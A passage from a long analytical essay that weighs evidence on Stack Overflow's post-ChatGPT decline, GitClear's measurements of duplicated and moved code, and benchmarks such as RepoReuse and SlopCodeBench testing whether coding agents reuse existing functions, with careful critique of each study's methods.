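A 2026 working paper by Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland, *When Effort Stops Signalling*, gives more reason to worry about experts. Ching followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors over 17 months and compared them by reputation, the points users earn when others value their posts. *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar* (InfrastructureNews, 2026) reports that less established users tended to leave first, but high-reputation users left at an accelerating rate and gradually closed the gap.

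The rate at which one group leaves can be rising and still be lower than another group's. Suppose 10% of low-reputation users leave every month, while the monthly rate for high-reputation users rises from 2% to 6%. Low-reputation users are still more likely to leave, even though the rate is rising only among high-reputation users.

The two studies could both be right, because they measured different things:

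- **Period:** Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues averaged over six months. If experts' departures sped up gradually, an average over the first six months would have missed most of it.
- **Measure:** They counted posts, while Ching studied departures. A 15% fall in experts' posts could mean that some experts left or that all of them stayed and wrote less.
- **Sample:** They used every post on the site and grouped authors by number of posts. Ching's contributors are equivalent to less than 3% of the 926,739 people who posted in the year before ChatGPT, and reputation isn't the same as experience. Somebody who has asked 150 ignored questions has plenty of posts and little reputation.

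Applying one definition of leaving to the same users over the same months would settle how much of the disagreement is real.

### Why experts might leave

Ching explains the departures as "signal compression". A good answer used to show that its author knew the subject. Once anyone can produce a similar-looking answer with AI, the effort earns less recognition, and people who spent years acquiring the knowledge have the most to lose. Simpler explanations also fit the departures.

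One explanation for the drop in experienced users' activity is that people who visit to answer questions have less reason to return when fewer are asked. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest a related reason, that an answer gets less attention as the audience shrinks. They found that experienced users cut back more on answering than on asking.

Kim and colleagues found much the same among "producers", people whose posts were at least 80% answers in the year before ChatGPT. Producers' answers dropped immediately after the release and kept declining for the next year, but they asked about as many questions as before, which suggests they hadn't simply lost interest in the site. Habitual askers asked fewer questions and posted more answers each on average. However, the number of habitual askers who answered anything fell from 7,308 to 3,413, and the average rose partly because the least active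 ones had stopped. The higher average is therefore weak evidence that new people were replacing the experts.

Anger at the company may also have driven some contributors away. *Productivity Gain, Community Strain* (Scholtz, Griva and colleagues, 2026) examines reactions to Stack Overflow's AI projects and its partnerships with Google and OpenAI. The post about the OpenAI deal, announced in May 2024, received 1,065 more downvotes than upvotes. Some users deleted their own answers or replaced them with gibberish. One user complained, "We are literally curating Google's data set for free". People who respond to company announcements are probably angrier than the average contributor, and Scholtz and colleagues don't claim that the deals caused the departures. But the data don't show whether experts left over unpaid work or because they felt that AI had devalued their skill.

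### Newcomers who don't come back

Findings on new users also conflict. Burtch, Lee and Chen found a sharp fall in posts by new users, in contrast to the 8% reduction for first-time posters. A third study, by Junlei Du and colleagues at Beijing Normal University, looked at whether newcomers stayed. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) reports that on the Stack Exchange sites where AI answers best, the share of newcomers still active after a year fell by close to half after ChatGPT's release, with little change among committed regulars.

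Lower retention could explain part of the pattern in the table. A user's first post counts in the top row and their second in the row below. If newcomers kept arriving with one question but fewer returned with another, the top row would fall only a little and the second row a lot. Nobody has tested this directly on the same data, and lower retention among newcomers wouldn't explain why more experienced users also cut back.

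Retaining newcomers matters because they become the site's later experts. A site can keep most of its regulars for several years while failing to replace them, and its answers may look as good as ever until those regulars leave.

### Reddit as a comparison

In *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Boston University, 2025), Burtch, Lee and Chen also compared Stack Overflow with programming communities on Reddit and found no evidence that activity in the Reddit communities had declined. They attribute the difference to Reddit's "social fabric", the ties that give people a reason to stay even when a chatbot can answer their technical questions.

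The comparison is suggestive, but the sites differ in too many ways for it to isolate the effect of social ties. Programmers use Reddit to argue about languages, share news and complain about their jobs. ChatGPT was a poor replacement for any of that, so a community could lose many of its technical questions and stay busy. Some people who gave up on Stack Overflow may also have moved to Reddit, which could hide a loss of activity there. The data cover only about 15 weeks after ChatGPT's release.

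Comparing stronger and weaker communities within Reddit would be a better test. Kim and colleagues cite research that found expert users had reduced their activity in certain communities with a high proportion of loyal members. If social ties protected communities in general, experts should have been especially unlikely to cut back there. But newcomers posted more in communities about factual topics, perhaps because ChatGPT helped them write. Social ties may therefore sustain a community's total activity even when its experts contribute less.

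### Training on answers that people no longer write

ChatGPT was trained partly on public questions and answers about programming, and its availability gives people less reason to write new ones. If future models need new public answers to learn about new tools, AI could damage its own supply of training data. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compare this to the older "paradox of re-use", in which Google displays facts from Wikipedia and people have less need to visit the site. They liken training a model on AI-written text to photocopying a photocopy, and doubt that such text can replace the missing human answers.

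*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) discusses an economic model of this problem. People who work on a hard problem produce a solution for themselves and, as a by-product, a little public knowledge. AI supplies the solution without the by-product, so people put in less effort, public knowledge deteriorates, and eventually the AI that relies on it does too. In the model, this leads to collapse only if people cut their effort sharply once AI meets their immediate needs. Collapse is unlikely if professional norms, curiosity or obligations keep them working.

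Stack Overflow's figures show how quickly people can stop publishing, but publishing less isn't quite the same as making less effort. A programmer may still spend an afternoon tracking down a bug with an assistant and have no reason to write it up. The knowledge then exists in a chat log and perhaps in the corrected code.

AI companies can train models on sources other than Stack Overflow. One is chats, in which users describe problems, try the suggested fixes and report whether they worked. Others are documentation, which explains new versions of software, and public code, which shows how people use them. Computers can also check many programming answers, which is harder in most other subjects. A model can write a function, run it against tests and learn from the attempts that pass, without anybody posting a solution.

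Models became much better at programming while Stack Overflow received fewer and fewer questions, so they evidently didn't need a steady flow of new ones, though they still had the old archive. Tests only help when somebody knows what the correct result should be. If a payment service occasionally rejects valid cards for an undocumented reason, running tests on the model's own code won't reveal that reason, so somebody has to encounter the problem and record it.

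Private chats don't replace a public archive, even if they are excellent training data. Anyone can find a Stack Overflow answer with a search engine, correct it or train a model on it. A chat about the payment service helps one programmer, and may help the company that owns the assistant. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that this could entrench the leading AI companies, because they would have both the most users and exclusive access to what those users reveal. Other programmers would benefit only if the knowledge reached a model they use, and they would have no public discussion to check the model's answer against.

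## GitClear's measurements of duplicated and moved code

Programmers also reuse code inside their own companies, where outsiders usually can't see it. GitClear, which sells code analytics, has access to its customers' repositories and has published several reports on how code has changed since AI assistants arrived. GitClear concludes that programmers now duplicate more code and reuse less existing code. It also sells tools for finding duplication, so it benefits when companies worry about the problem.

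### How GitClear classifies changed lines

A commit is a set of changes that a programmer saves to a repository. Most analytics tools count only the lines that each commit adds and deletes. Harding and Kloster (2024), in *Coding on Copilot*, describe GitClear's finer categories, of which four matter most here:

- **Added:** a new line that isn't a small edit to an existing one.
- **Updated:** an existing line with no more than about three words changed.
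- **Moved:** a line that someone cuts from one place and pastes into another file or function, with no change except to its indentation.
- **Copy/pasted:** identical lines that appear in several files or functions within the same commit.

GitClear treats moved lines as a sign of reuse because programmers often move code so that more than one feature can use it. For example, when a new feature needs a function written for an earlier one, a programmer may move the function to a shared file. This is a form of refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does.

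Suppose a billing program contains this function, which turns "J. Smith-Jones" into "j smith jones" so that the program can match names typed in different ways:

```python
def clean_name(text):
    text = text.replace(".", "")
    text = text.replace("-", " ")
    words = text.lower().split()
    return " ".join(words)
```

The payroll program now needs to do the same thing. A programmer can cut the function out of the billing file, paste it into a new file called `names.py`, and add one line to both programs:

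```python
from names import clean_name
```

GitClear would record five moved lines. (Read literally, its definitions would also class the two identical import lines as copy/pasted, unless its software makes an exception for imports.)

Alternatively, an assistant can write a separate function for payroll:

```python
def normalize_employee(name):
    name = name.lower().replace(".", "")
    return " ".join(name.replace("-", " ").split())
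```

This does the same job, but GitClear would record three added lines and no moved ones. If the company later decides to keep hyphens in names, someone has to find and change both functions.

The new function doesn't count as copy/pasted either, because its wording is different. Even an exact copy would count as added, since the billing function was already in the repository and GitClear only looks for copies within a single commit. Harding and Kloster acknowledge this gap and guess that the real amount of copying might be double what they measured. GitClear's later reports also count duplicated blocks of at least five lines, which should catch more exact copies but probably not reworded ones.

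Moved lines are an indirect measure of reuse. Once `clean_name` is in the shared file, the hiring team can import it without moving any lines, so a repository with well-organised shared code could have plenty of reuse and hardly any moved lines. Programmers also move functions to tidy up long files, even if no other code will call them.

### The 2025 report

GitClear's *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025) covers 211 million changed lines from January 2020 to December 2024. Moved lines made up about 25% of changes in 2021 but less than 10% in 2024. Their share fell by 44% in the last year, according to the software practitioner Bowley in *Gitclear’s latest report indicates GenAI is having a negative impact*. In 2024, copy/pasted lines outnumbered moved lines for the first time.

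Accounts of the report give different figures for the growth in duplication. GitClear's own headline is "4x more code cloning". LeadDev's *How AI generated code compounds technical debt* (2025), an article on a site for engineering managers, reports an eightfold increase during 2024 in duplicated blocks of five or more lines. It also says duplication was ten times as common as two years earlier. GitClear's *Canonical List of Data-Backed AI Developer Productivity and Code Quality Research* says copy/pasted lines rose from 8% of changes to 18%, slightly more than double. It dates these figures to 2021–2025, although the report's data end in 2024. The figures probably differ partly because some count blocks and others count lines.

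### The 2026 report

GitClear's 2026 report, with the software company GitKraken, covers 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) gives the main results:

| Measure | What it counts | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Duplication | Five or more repeated lines in a row | +81% |
| Moved code | Existing code that programmers rearrange | −70% |
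| Legacy refactoring | Updates to, or removals of, code untouched for over a year | −74% |
| Functional connectivity | Calls to other functions in new commits | −35% |

The fall in function calls is the most direct evidence about reuse, because calling a function is how a program reuses it. But LeadDev's description doesn't separate calls to long-standing shared functions from calls to functions the programmer has just written. An assistant that writes one long function where a person would have written five short ones would also lower the count, without replacing any existing code.

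LeadDev calls the baseline "pre-AI", but the data start in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. Harding and Kloster assumed in an earlier report that about 30% of developers were already using AI in 2023. If that is the base year for every measure, the figures omit any changes during the first wave of adoption.

The results are also hard to reconcile with the eightfold rise in duplication that LeadDev reported for 2024. If both figures came from the same measure and the same repositories, duplication would have had to fall by more than three-quarters after 2024 to end up only 81% above its 2023 level. Yet Bill Harding, GitClear's chief executive, says of the latest data that it's "encouraging that the duplication didn't increase as much", which suggests that it was still rising, but more slowly. GitClear must have changed the measure, the base or the sample between the two reports.

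Harding's remark suggests that duplication may be levelling off. Harding also sees only a modest rise in churn, meaning code that programmers rewrite or delete within two weeks of writing it, but still worries about the neglect of older code.

#### What the figures say about libraries

Moved lines can't show whether programmers are using fewer libraries from npm or PyPI, although LeadDev says the fall in reuse marks "a shift away from shared libraries". If a team replaces 500 lines of its own code with a package, GitClear records 500 deleted lines and a few added ones. If the team later removes the package and has an assistant write the 500 lines again, GitClear records 500 added lines. The first change increases library use and the second reduces it, but neither involves a moved line.

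Harding told LeadDev that AI "creates a new package" for everything a developer wants. In context, this seems to mean that assistants rebuild code that already exists in a repository instead of reusing it. That would reduce the use of shared components, but programmers could still be installing as many outside libraries as ever.

### When the share falls because the total grows

Suppose a team changes 100 lines a week, of which 10 are moved. It then starts using an assistant, which writes 200 extra lines a week, while the programmers refactor as much as before. The team now moves 10 lines out of 300, so the moved share has fallen by two-thirds, from 10% to 3.3%.

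Harding and Kloster's appendix gives the raw counts, so it's possible to see how much this matters in practice. Between 2021 and 2023 the moved share fell by almost a third, but the number of moved lines barely changed:

| Moved lines | 2021 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all changed lines | 24.7% | 16.9% | −31% |
| Total | 9.04 million | 9.04 million | 0% |
| Per commit | 14.5 | 8.9 | −39% |
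| Per person committing code | 515 | 417 | −19% |

The last row is probably the best guide to what programmers were doing, because the number of people in the data also grew. That measure did fall, but much less than the share did.

The growth of new code doesn't seem to explain the drop in the share of moved lines in 2024. Subtracting the 153 million lines in the 2024 report from the 211 million in the 2025 report leaves about 58 million for 2024, only slightly more than the 53 million in 2023. If fewer than 10% of those were moved, the number of moved lines was below 5.8 million, down by more than a third in a year. This suggests that programmers were rearranging less code, assuming that GitClear didn't revise its figures for earlier years or drop many repositories.

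Growth in new code could explain much of the 70% fall in the 2026 report. LeadDev doesn't say what the figure is a share of. If it is a share of all changes, a 3.3-fold increase in total changes would produce the whole fall even if the number of moved lines stayed the same. *Coding Agents Broke Git's Scaling Math. GitHub Is Rebuilding to Keep Up* (Smith, 2026) reports that GitHub recorded 7.38 billion commits in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. The output of GitClear's commercial customers may have grown much more slowly, since much of GitHub's growth could come from agents working on new personal projects.

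The same reasoning applies to function calls. If a company makes five times as many commits and each contains 35% fewer calls, its commits still contain more than three times as many calls in total.

#### Changes to old code

The share of revisions that are legacy refactoring is even more sensitive to the amount of new code. In Harding and Kloster's data, changes to code between one and two years old fell from 4.4% of all revisions in 2022 to 3.0% in 2023, a drop of 31%. The number of such changes rose by 6%, but the number per person fell by about 10%.

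New repositories lower the figure too. A project that started eight months ago has no code that is a year old, so it can't have legacy refactoring. If AI leads companies to start many more projects, the average will fall even if they maintain their old projects as before. Programmers can reuse an old function for years without editing it, so a drop in edits to old code doesn't necessarily mean less reuse.

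#### Duplicated code

GitClear found that copy/pasted lines rose from 8.4% of changes in 2021 to 10.5% in 2023, a relative increase of 24%. Growth in the total number of changes can't explain this, because the share rises only if duplicated lines grow faster than everything else. This makes GitClear's duplication results stronger than its results for moved code.

That is the increase in the share of copy/pasted lines. Their number rose by 82% over the same two years, close to the 81% rise in duplication in the 2026 report. LeadDev doesn't say whether that 81% is a rate or a count. If it is a count, duplication may have grown more slowly than code as a whole.

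Some duplication is also fairly harmless. Automated tests often repeat the same few lines of setup, so a team that writes more tests will usually duplicate more code. Harding and Kloster didn't separate tests from other code, and they say that counting them together probably affected how much duplication they found.

### Whether AI caused the changes

GitClear's yearly trends have no comparison group without AI tools. As evidence of a link to AI, the 2024 report cites a correlation of 0.98 between churn and the use of Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant. The correlation uses four yearly values, and the figures for how many developers used Copilot are rough guesses. Almost anything that rose steadily between 2020 and 2023 would have produced a similar correlation.

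The timing also fits poorly with AI assistants as the cause. More than half of the fall in the moved share between 2021 and 2023 happened in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year. Harding and Kloster put the share of developers using Copilot in 2022 at 5–10%. Even if a tenth of programmers had stopped moving code altogether, with everything else unchanged, the moved share would have fallen from 24.7% to about 23%, but it fell to 20.5%.

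A change in the sample may explain part of the gap. In 2022 the data covered 54% more repositories than in 2021 but only 5% more people, so GitClear had apparently added many small projects. Small projects may have less code to share between features, so their developers may have less reason to move it.

The 2026 report classifies a quarter of commits as AI-assisted. Even if those commits contained no moved lines and the other commits were the same as before, the AI-assisted ones would have to be seven times as large as the others, on average, to bring the moved share down by 70%. This isn't impossible, because agents write a lot of code at once and the report's count of AI-assisted commits probably misses code that people pasted from a chat window. But programmers may also have started moving less of their own code.

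#### Heavy users and non-users

*AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers* (Harding, 2026) comes closer to a test by comparing developers who use AI to different degrees. It covers 2,172 developer-weeks (each is one developer's work for one week) at commercial companies between September and December 2025. GitClear measured AI use directly through Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code.

Regular AI users produced 4.1 times as many copy/pasted lines as non-users, but their output was also 4.2 times as high, so they duplicated about as much code per unit of work. Their churn was disproportionately high, at 9.4 times the level of non-users.

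If AI makes programmers duplicate more, heavy users should have duplicated code at a higher rate. Harding's explanation for the equal rates is that senior engineers were the keenest users and removed duplicates before anyone else saw them. If so, which is plausible, the equal rates could hide an effect of AI, because senior engineers may have duplicated less than other people before they had it. Harding found that regular users' output was only about 25% higher than their own a year earlier, so most of the fourfold gap in output came from differences between the groups. Such differences could also explain the gap in duplication.

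Harding predicted that by the end of 2026, as less experienced developers took up AI, duplication would be highest among moderate AI users and lower among light and heavy users. That pattern would support the seniority explanation, although it would still come from comparing people who had chosen how much AI to use.

#### Studies from outside GitClear

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) has a better design. It uses difference-in-differences to estimate how adopting Cursor affected open source projects, and checks whether trends differed before adoption. Adoption raised lines added by 28.6% on average, but the only significant gains in speed came in the first two months. Warnings from static analysis (software that checks code for likely mistakes without running it) rose by 30.3% and code complexity by 41.6%, and both increases lasted beyond those two months.

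This is stronger evidence than GitClear's that AI can make code harder to maintain, at least in open source projects written in JavaScript, TypeScript or Python. It doesn't establish that AI increases duplication, because a function with ten nested conditions may have no duplicate, while two copies of `clean_name` would be simple and might produce no warnings. Some of the increase in warnings and complexity may also come from the projects having more code.

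Other research on maintainability gives mixed results. In an older randomised trial by GitHub, code written with Copilot scored about 2.5% higher for maintainability and 4.2% higher for conciseness. GitHub sells Copilot, and a short trial can't show whether people would keep a large repository free of duplicates over several years. Software Improvement Group's *State of Software 2026* (2026) finds that AI-generated code is less maintainable than human-written code, and that the gap widens as codebases grow. This could be because assistants overlook existing functions more often in large repositories, or because people give AI different kinds of work.

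Engineering Enablement (2026), a newsletter on developer productivity, reports the opposite trend in data from more than 500 companies. Maintainability improved by 3.8% between the first and second quarters of 2026, while developers' confidence that their changes wouldn't break anything fell by 6.1%. Maintainability here means how easy the code is to understand and change. It could therefore improve even if duplication increased, for example because an assistant can explain unfamiliar code.

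A stronger test of GitClear's claim would apply the Cursor study's method to duplicated functions and calls to shared code. Benchmarks can test part of the claim more directly by giving an agent a repository that already contains the function it needs and checking whether the agent calls that function or writes another.

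## Tests of whether coding agents reuse the code in front of them

*Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) presents RepoReuse, a benchmark in which coding agents work inside five real Python libraries. It measures how many of the useful existing functions the agents call. The benchmark covers shared components within one repository, so it doesn't test whether agents install outside packages.

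### How RepoReuse works

The benchmark has 75 chains of five tasks. Each task is to write a new file with three functions that goes alongside the library's own code. Some chains add features to seaborn, a library for drawing statistical charts.

An AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote the tasks. For each task, it started from a function deep inside the library, followed the calls from one function to another, and collected a few related functions. It then wrote a description of a new feature and a reference solution that calls those functions. Automatic checks confirmed that each reference solution worked and called them. The description leaves out the functions' names so that an agent can't find them with a text search.

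The agent starts each task with no record of its earlier conversations, but the files it wrote stay in the repository. From the second task on, it can therefore reuse both the repository's original code and its own. On average, each task calls for 1.9 functions from the original repository and 2.4 that the agent wrote. The task description lists the agent's earlier functions, explains what each one does, and encourages the agent to reuse them.

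The agents also had a general instruction to find and reuse existing modules "where it makes sense", and a rule against modifying existing files. The rule probably caused some rewriting. A programmer can often add an option to a function that does nearly the right thing, or split off the useful half, but these agents had to call each function as it was or write their own.

### How RepoReuse scores an agent

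Ma and colleagues compare the agent's code with the reference solution, using three main measures:

- **Reuse rate:** the share of the existing functions in the reference solution that the agent's code also calls directly.
- **Recall:** the share of those functions whose code the agent opened during the task. Seeing a single line is enough.
- **Duplicated-chain rate:** the share of chains in which the agent has so far rewritten at least one of those functions. A rewrite means that the agent's code doesn't call the function but does call at least 80% of the functions that it calls. Functions that call fewer than three others don't count, and neither do calls to Python's built-in functions.

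An invented example, based on the payroll program from the last section, shows how this works. The repository already contains `clean_name` and `read_date`. In the first task the agent wrote `match_staff` and `monthly_pay`. The reference solution to the second task calls all four, but the agent's solution calls only two:

| Function | Origin | Agent opened it | Agent called it |
|---|---|---|---|
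| `clean_name` | Repository | Yes | Yes |
| `read_date` | Repository | No | No |
| `match_staff` | Agent | Yes | Yes |
| `monthly_pay` | Agent | Yes | No |

For repository functions, recall and reuse are both 1/2. For the agent's own functions, recall is 2/2 and reuse is 1/2. If `monthly_pay` calls five other functions and the agent's new code calls four of them, the overlap is 80%. The chain then counts as duplicated for this task and every later one, even if the new code passes all its tests.

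The scores can understate an agent's reuse because only direct calls count. An agent gets no credit for calling a public function that itself calls `read_date`. The duplication measure can also be too lenient, since it misses copies of short functions and copies that do the same job with different helper functions.

### Results for four models

Ma and colleagues tested four models in two agent frameworks, the software that lets a model read files and run commands. The mini-SWE-agent framework gives the model only a command line, while OpenCode adds tools for reading, searching and editing files.

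| Framework and model | Repository functions reused | Own functions reused | Tasks that passed every test | Duplicated chains after five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.8% | 71.1% | 48.8% | 60.0% |
| mini-SWE-agent, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash | 68.8% | 84.2% | 66.4% | 33.3% |
| mini-SWE-agent, Qwen3.7-plus | 48.9% | 67.7% | 27.7% | 57.3% |
| mini-SWE-agent, GLM-5.3 | 55.3% | 71.7% | 44.3% | 58.7% |
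| OpenCode, GPT-5.6 Terra | 61.6% | 67.0% | 44.5% | 52.0% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash | 75.7% | 86.4% | 72.3% | 25.3% |
| OpenCode, Qwen3.7-plus | 50.5% | 67.8% | 30.4% | 69.3% |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.3 | 56.1% | 73.7% | 44.3% | 50.7% |

The agents reused existing code, but unreliably. Every configuration reused about half or more of the repository functions without being told which ones to look for. Even the best configuration, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash in OpenCode, missed 24.3% of the repository functions and 13.6% of its own functions.

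The models that reused more code also solved more tasks. This doesn't show that reuse made them more successful, because a better model may do more of both. Part of the link also comes from the benchmark's design. GPT-5.6 Sol was told to write tasks that depend on details visible only in the library's source, such as the order in which a function returns its results. An agent that calls the original function gets those details right automatically.

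### Changes from the first task to the fifth

Averaged over the eight configurations, the agents' behaviour changed as follows:

| | First task | Fifth task |
|---|---|---|
| Repository functions opened | 83.6% | 35.4% |
| Repository functions reused | 64.5% | 61.2% |
| Own functions reused | 83.9% (second task) | 69.1% |
| Duplicated chains | 13.8% | 50.8% |

Ma and colleagues report that pass rates barely changed over the same five tasks, so a benchmark that only runs tests would not have detected any of this.

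In later tasks, the agents read far less of the repository but reused almost as much of it. By the fifth task they called 61.2% of the repository functions but opened only 35.4%, so they must have called at least a quarter of the functions without opening them. Ma and colleagues think the agents probably copied these calls from their own earlier files. The models may also remember popular libraries like seaborn from training.

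The share of chains containing a duplicate is cumulative, so it can rise even if agents don't duplicate code more often as they go. If an agent had a 13.8% chance of duplicating something in each task, the share after five tasks would be 1 − 0.862<sup>5</sup>, or about 52%. The actual figure was 50.8%, so agents seem to have added duplicates at a fairly steady rate.

The decline is clearer for the agents' own code, where reuse fell in all eight configurations, by between 8 and 24 percentage points. One possible reason is that the list of earlier functions grows from three at the second task to twelve at the fifth, which makes it harder to choose the right one. The earlier functions may also be less suited to the later tasks.

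### Failing to find code and declining to use it

An agent can fail to find an existing function, or find it and write its own version anyway. Better search would help only with the first problem. Ma and colleagues distinguish the two by checking whether the agent had opened each function it didn't call.

In the first task, agents opened 83.6% of the repository functions and called 64.5%, so they opened at least 19.1% without calling them, more than half of the 35.5% they did not call. In the fifth task, agents did not open most of the repository functions, so failing to find them could explain a larger share of the uncalled functions.

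The agents almost always found their own code. Every configuration opened at least 98.9% of the relevant functions, but most failed to reuse more than a quarter of them.

Ma and colleagues describe one such case from a seaborn chain. In the fourth task, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash wrote `center_within_groups`, which subtracts each group's average from the values in that group. The fifth task asked for summaries of values centred the same way. The agent read its entire earlier function but then reimplemented the centring in a 262-line file. The reference solution called the existing function and needed 68 lines. The agent's version passed all ten tests.

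The agent's choice was understandable, because the earlier function returns its results as rows of plain values, which any code built on it has to take apart again. A programmer might have changed that function to return something more convenient, but the benchmark's rules forbid it.

### A list of functions or the full source code

Ma and colleagues also varied the information in the task description about the agent's earlier work. They used OpenCode with Qwen3.7-plus and kept the agent's earlier files in the repository in every version. From the second task on, the description contained the usual list of functions, the complete source code, or no information about those files.

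| Information about earlier work | Own functions reused | Tasks that passed every test | Duplicated chains after five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 30.4% | 89.3% |
| List of functions | 67.8% | 30.4% | 69.3% |
| Full source code | 29.2% | 27.7% | 94.7% |

The list more than doubled the agent's reuse of its own code, but the full source code made no real difference. The task description included every line of that source code, so lack of access can't explain the result.

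However, the experiment doesn't show that a short list works better than source code, because only the list came with its own encouragement to reuse the functions. The note with the list also introduced the modules as already part of the repository, while the note with the source code described the files as submitted in earlier rounds, which an agent might take for background information. Testing the list without encouragement, and the source code with it, would separate these causes.

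All three versions included the general instruction to find and reuse existing modules. With no other information, the agent reused only 30.0% of its own functions, so the instruction alone wasn't enough for this model.

Agents given the list reused fewer of the repository's functions, 50.5% against 58.9% for agents with no information about their earlier work. The agents without that information explored more widely, opening about twice as many files per task. The list still raised overall reuse from roughly 43% to 60%, weighting the rates by the average of 1.9 repository functions and 2.4 of the agent's own. A list that also covered the repository's functions might avoid the trade-off, but this experiment didn't include one.

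### Comparisons with human programmers

RepoReuse doesn't compare agents with human programmers, so its results show that agents leave reusable code unused, but not that replacing programmers with agents reduces reuse. A programmer who had never seen seaborn's internal code would also miss some useful functions, and might do worse than the agents.

*More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Jaisri and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with humans by measuring how closely the new functions in 617 pull requests resembled existing functions in the same project. All the pull requests were to crewAI, an open source Python project for building AI agents.

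Their method uses a model that turns each function into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that functions with similar purposes get similar vectors even if their wording differs. It should therefore recognise that `normalize_employee` repeats `clean_name`, which a search for identical lines would miss. The score for a pull request *P* is:

$$\text{score}(P) = \max_{f \in \text{new}} \; \max_{g \in \text{existing}} \cos(\mathbf{v}(f), \mathbf{v}(g))$$

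Here **v**(*f*) is the vector for a new function and **v**(*g*) the vector for an existing one. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. A pull request's score is the highest cosine between any of its new functions and any existing one. If a pull request adds two functions whose closest matches score 0.35 and 0.62, its score is 0.62. Huang and colleagues used another tool to exclude functions that were only moved or renamed.

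The average score was 0.2867 for agents and 0.1532 for humans, a statistically significant difference. Huang and colleagues conclude that agents often write redundant code instead of reusing existing code.

#### Why the scores are weak evidence of copying

A true copy should score close to 1, so averages of 0.29 and 0.15 are far too low to suggest that a typical pull request contains one. Agents and humans differed mainly in scores from 0.3 to 0.8. Functions in that range may be similar only in subject or structure, such as two functions that load different settings files.

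Huang and colleagues also don't say how they scored pull requests that add no functions. Suppose these score zero and all others score 0.6, whether an agent or a human wrote them. If half of the agents' pull requests add a function but a quarter of the humans' do, the averages are 0.30 and 0.15. That is almost exactly the reported gap, even though the agents' and humans' new functions resemble old ones equally.

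The number of new functions in a pull request also affects its score. The score keeps only the closest match, and a pull request with ten new functions has more chances of a close match than a pull request with one. Comparing agents and humans on pull requests of the same size, and having people check the highest-scoring pairs, would make the result much stronger. Huang and colleagues checked only ten results by hand.

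#### How reviewers reacted

Huang and colleagues also used a language model to classify the emotions in review comments on a wider set of 3,858 pull requests. Most comments were neutral. Agents' pull requests drew more neutral, joyful and sad comments, while humans' drew more anger, disgust, fear and surprise. Overall, reviewers didn't react more negatively to agents' work than to humans'.

Huang and colleagues suspect that AI-written code looks good enough to make reviewers less watchful, so redundant code gets through. This is possible, but the analysis doesn't compare each pull request's redundancy score with the comments on it. Reviewers may instead have noticed duplicates and politely asked for changes, or been less inclined to get angry with a machine.

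#### Maintenance after merging

If agents' code contained many harmful duplicates, it might need more work later. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed pull requests from five agents and from humans for 90 days after merging. No agent's code needed measurably more follow-up work per changed line than the humans' code. Projects later reversed 6.1% of the changes by OpenAI's Codex, 14.5% of those by Devin, another agent, and 11.5% of those by humans.

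This is somewhat reassuring about agents' code in general, but Kraishan didn't measure duplication, and a study like this one could easily miss the problems duplication causes. If somebody fixes a bug in `clean_name` six months later and forgets about `normalize_employee`, the mistake falls outside the study's 90 days. The forgotten copy also leads to no follow-up work until someone notices that it's wrong.

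### When agents extend their own programs

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents' code gets worse as they keep adding to it. Each of its 36 problems starts with an empty folder. The agent writes a small program and then extends it in several stages, for a total of 196 stages across the benchmark. Since the agent wrote everything in the folder, its failures to reuse code can't be explained by a badly organised repository that it inherited.

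Orlanski and colleagues measure "verbosity", the share of lines that repeat the structure of other lines or match a list of wasteful patterns, such as checks that can never fail. Verbosity rose in 75.5% of runs. It averaged 0.44 in the agents' code, compared with 0.19 in 473 open source Python repositories.

Duplication probably accounts for less than half of that gap. The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page lists repeated lines separately, and they make up 4.7% of the code by GPT-5.5 and 8.4% of that by Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The wasteful patterns cover 24.9% and 32.7% of the two models' code, respectively. Neither source gives a separate figure for repeated lines in the human repositories.

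The growth over time is better evidence about reuse. Repeated code grew by 96% over the course of the problems, while the agents' general style hardly changed (the density of wasteful patterns grew by just 0.3%).

In one program by Opus 4.7, for example, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. The first version used argparse, a module that comes with Python, to read command-line options. By the last stage the agent had replaced argparse with its own code, which had a nearly identical pair of branches for each of seven options and no shared helper function. Failing to find existing code can hardly explain the repetition, because the repeated lines were next to each other in the same function.

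Humans sometimes duplicate code on purpose. The transformers library, from the AI company Hugging Face, has a verbosity of 0.45, slightly above the agents' average, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models. The human repositories are also mostly much larger and older than the agents' programs. The comparison gives a rough idea of what normal code looks like, but it doesn't test people and agents on the same work.

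#### Newer models

Some models now outperform those tested in RepoReuse and SlopCodeBench. On Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, which uses tasks from 12 open source projects, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 leads with 61.8% of tasks solved. Two models tested in RepoReuse scored lower, with GPT-5.6 Terra solving 36.8% and DeepSeek-v4.1-flash solving 44%.

That benchmark also checks quality by having two AI models compare each solution with an expert's. The checks cover unnecessary code and how well the solution fits the project's existing patterns and libraries. Of Opus 5.5's attempts, 39.3% both worked and passed these checks. More than a third of its working solutions failed them, compared with more than 60% for the older Opus 4.7. Newer models therefore seem better at writing code that fits into a project, but the checks don't measure reuse separately from other qualities.

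### Instructions, function lists and indexes

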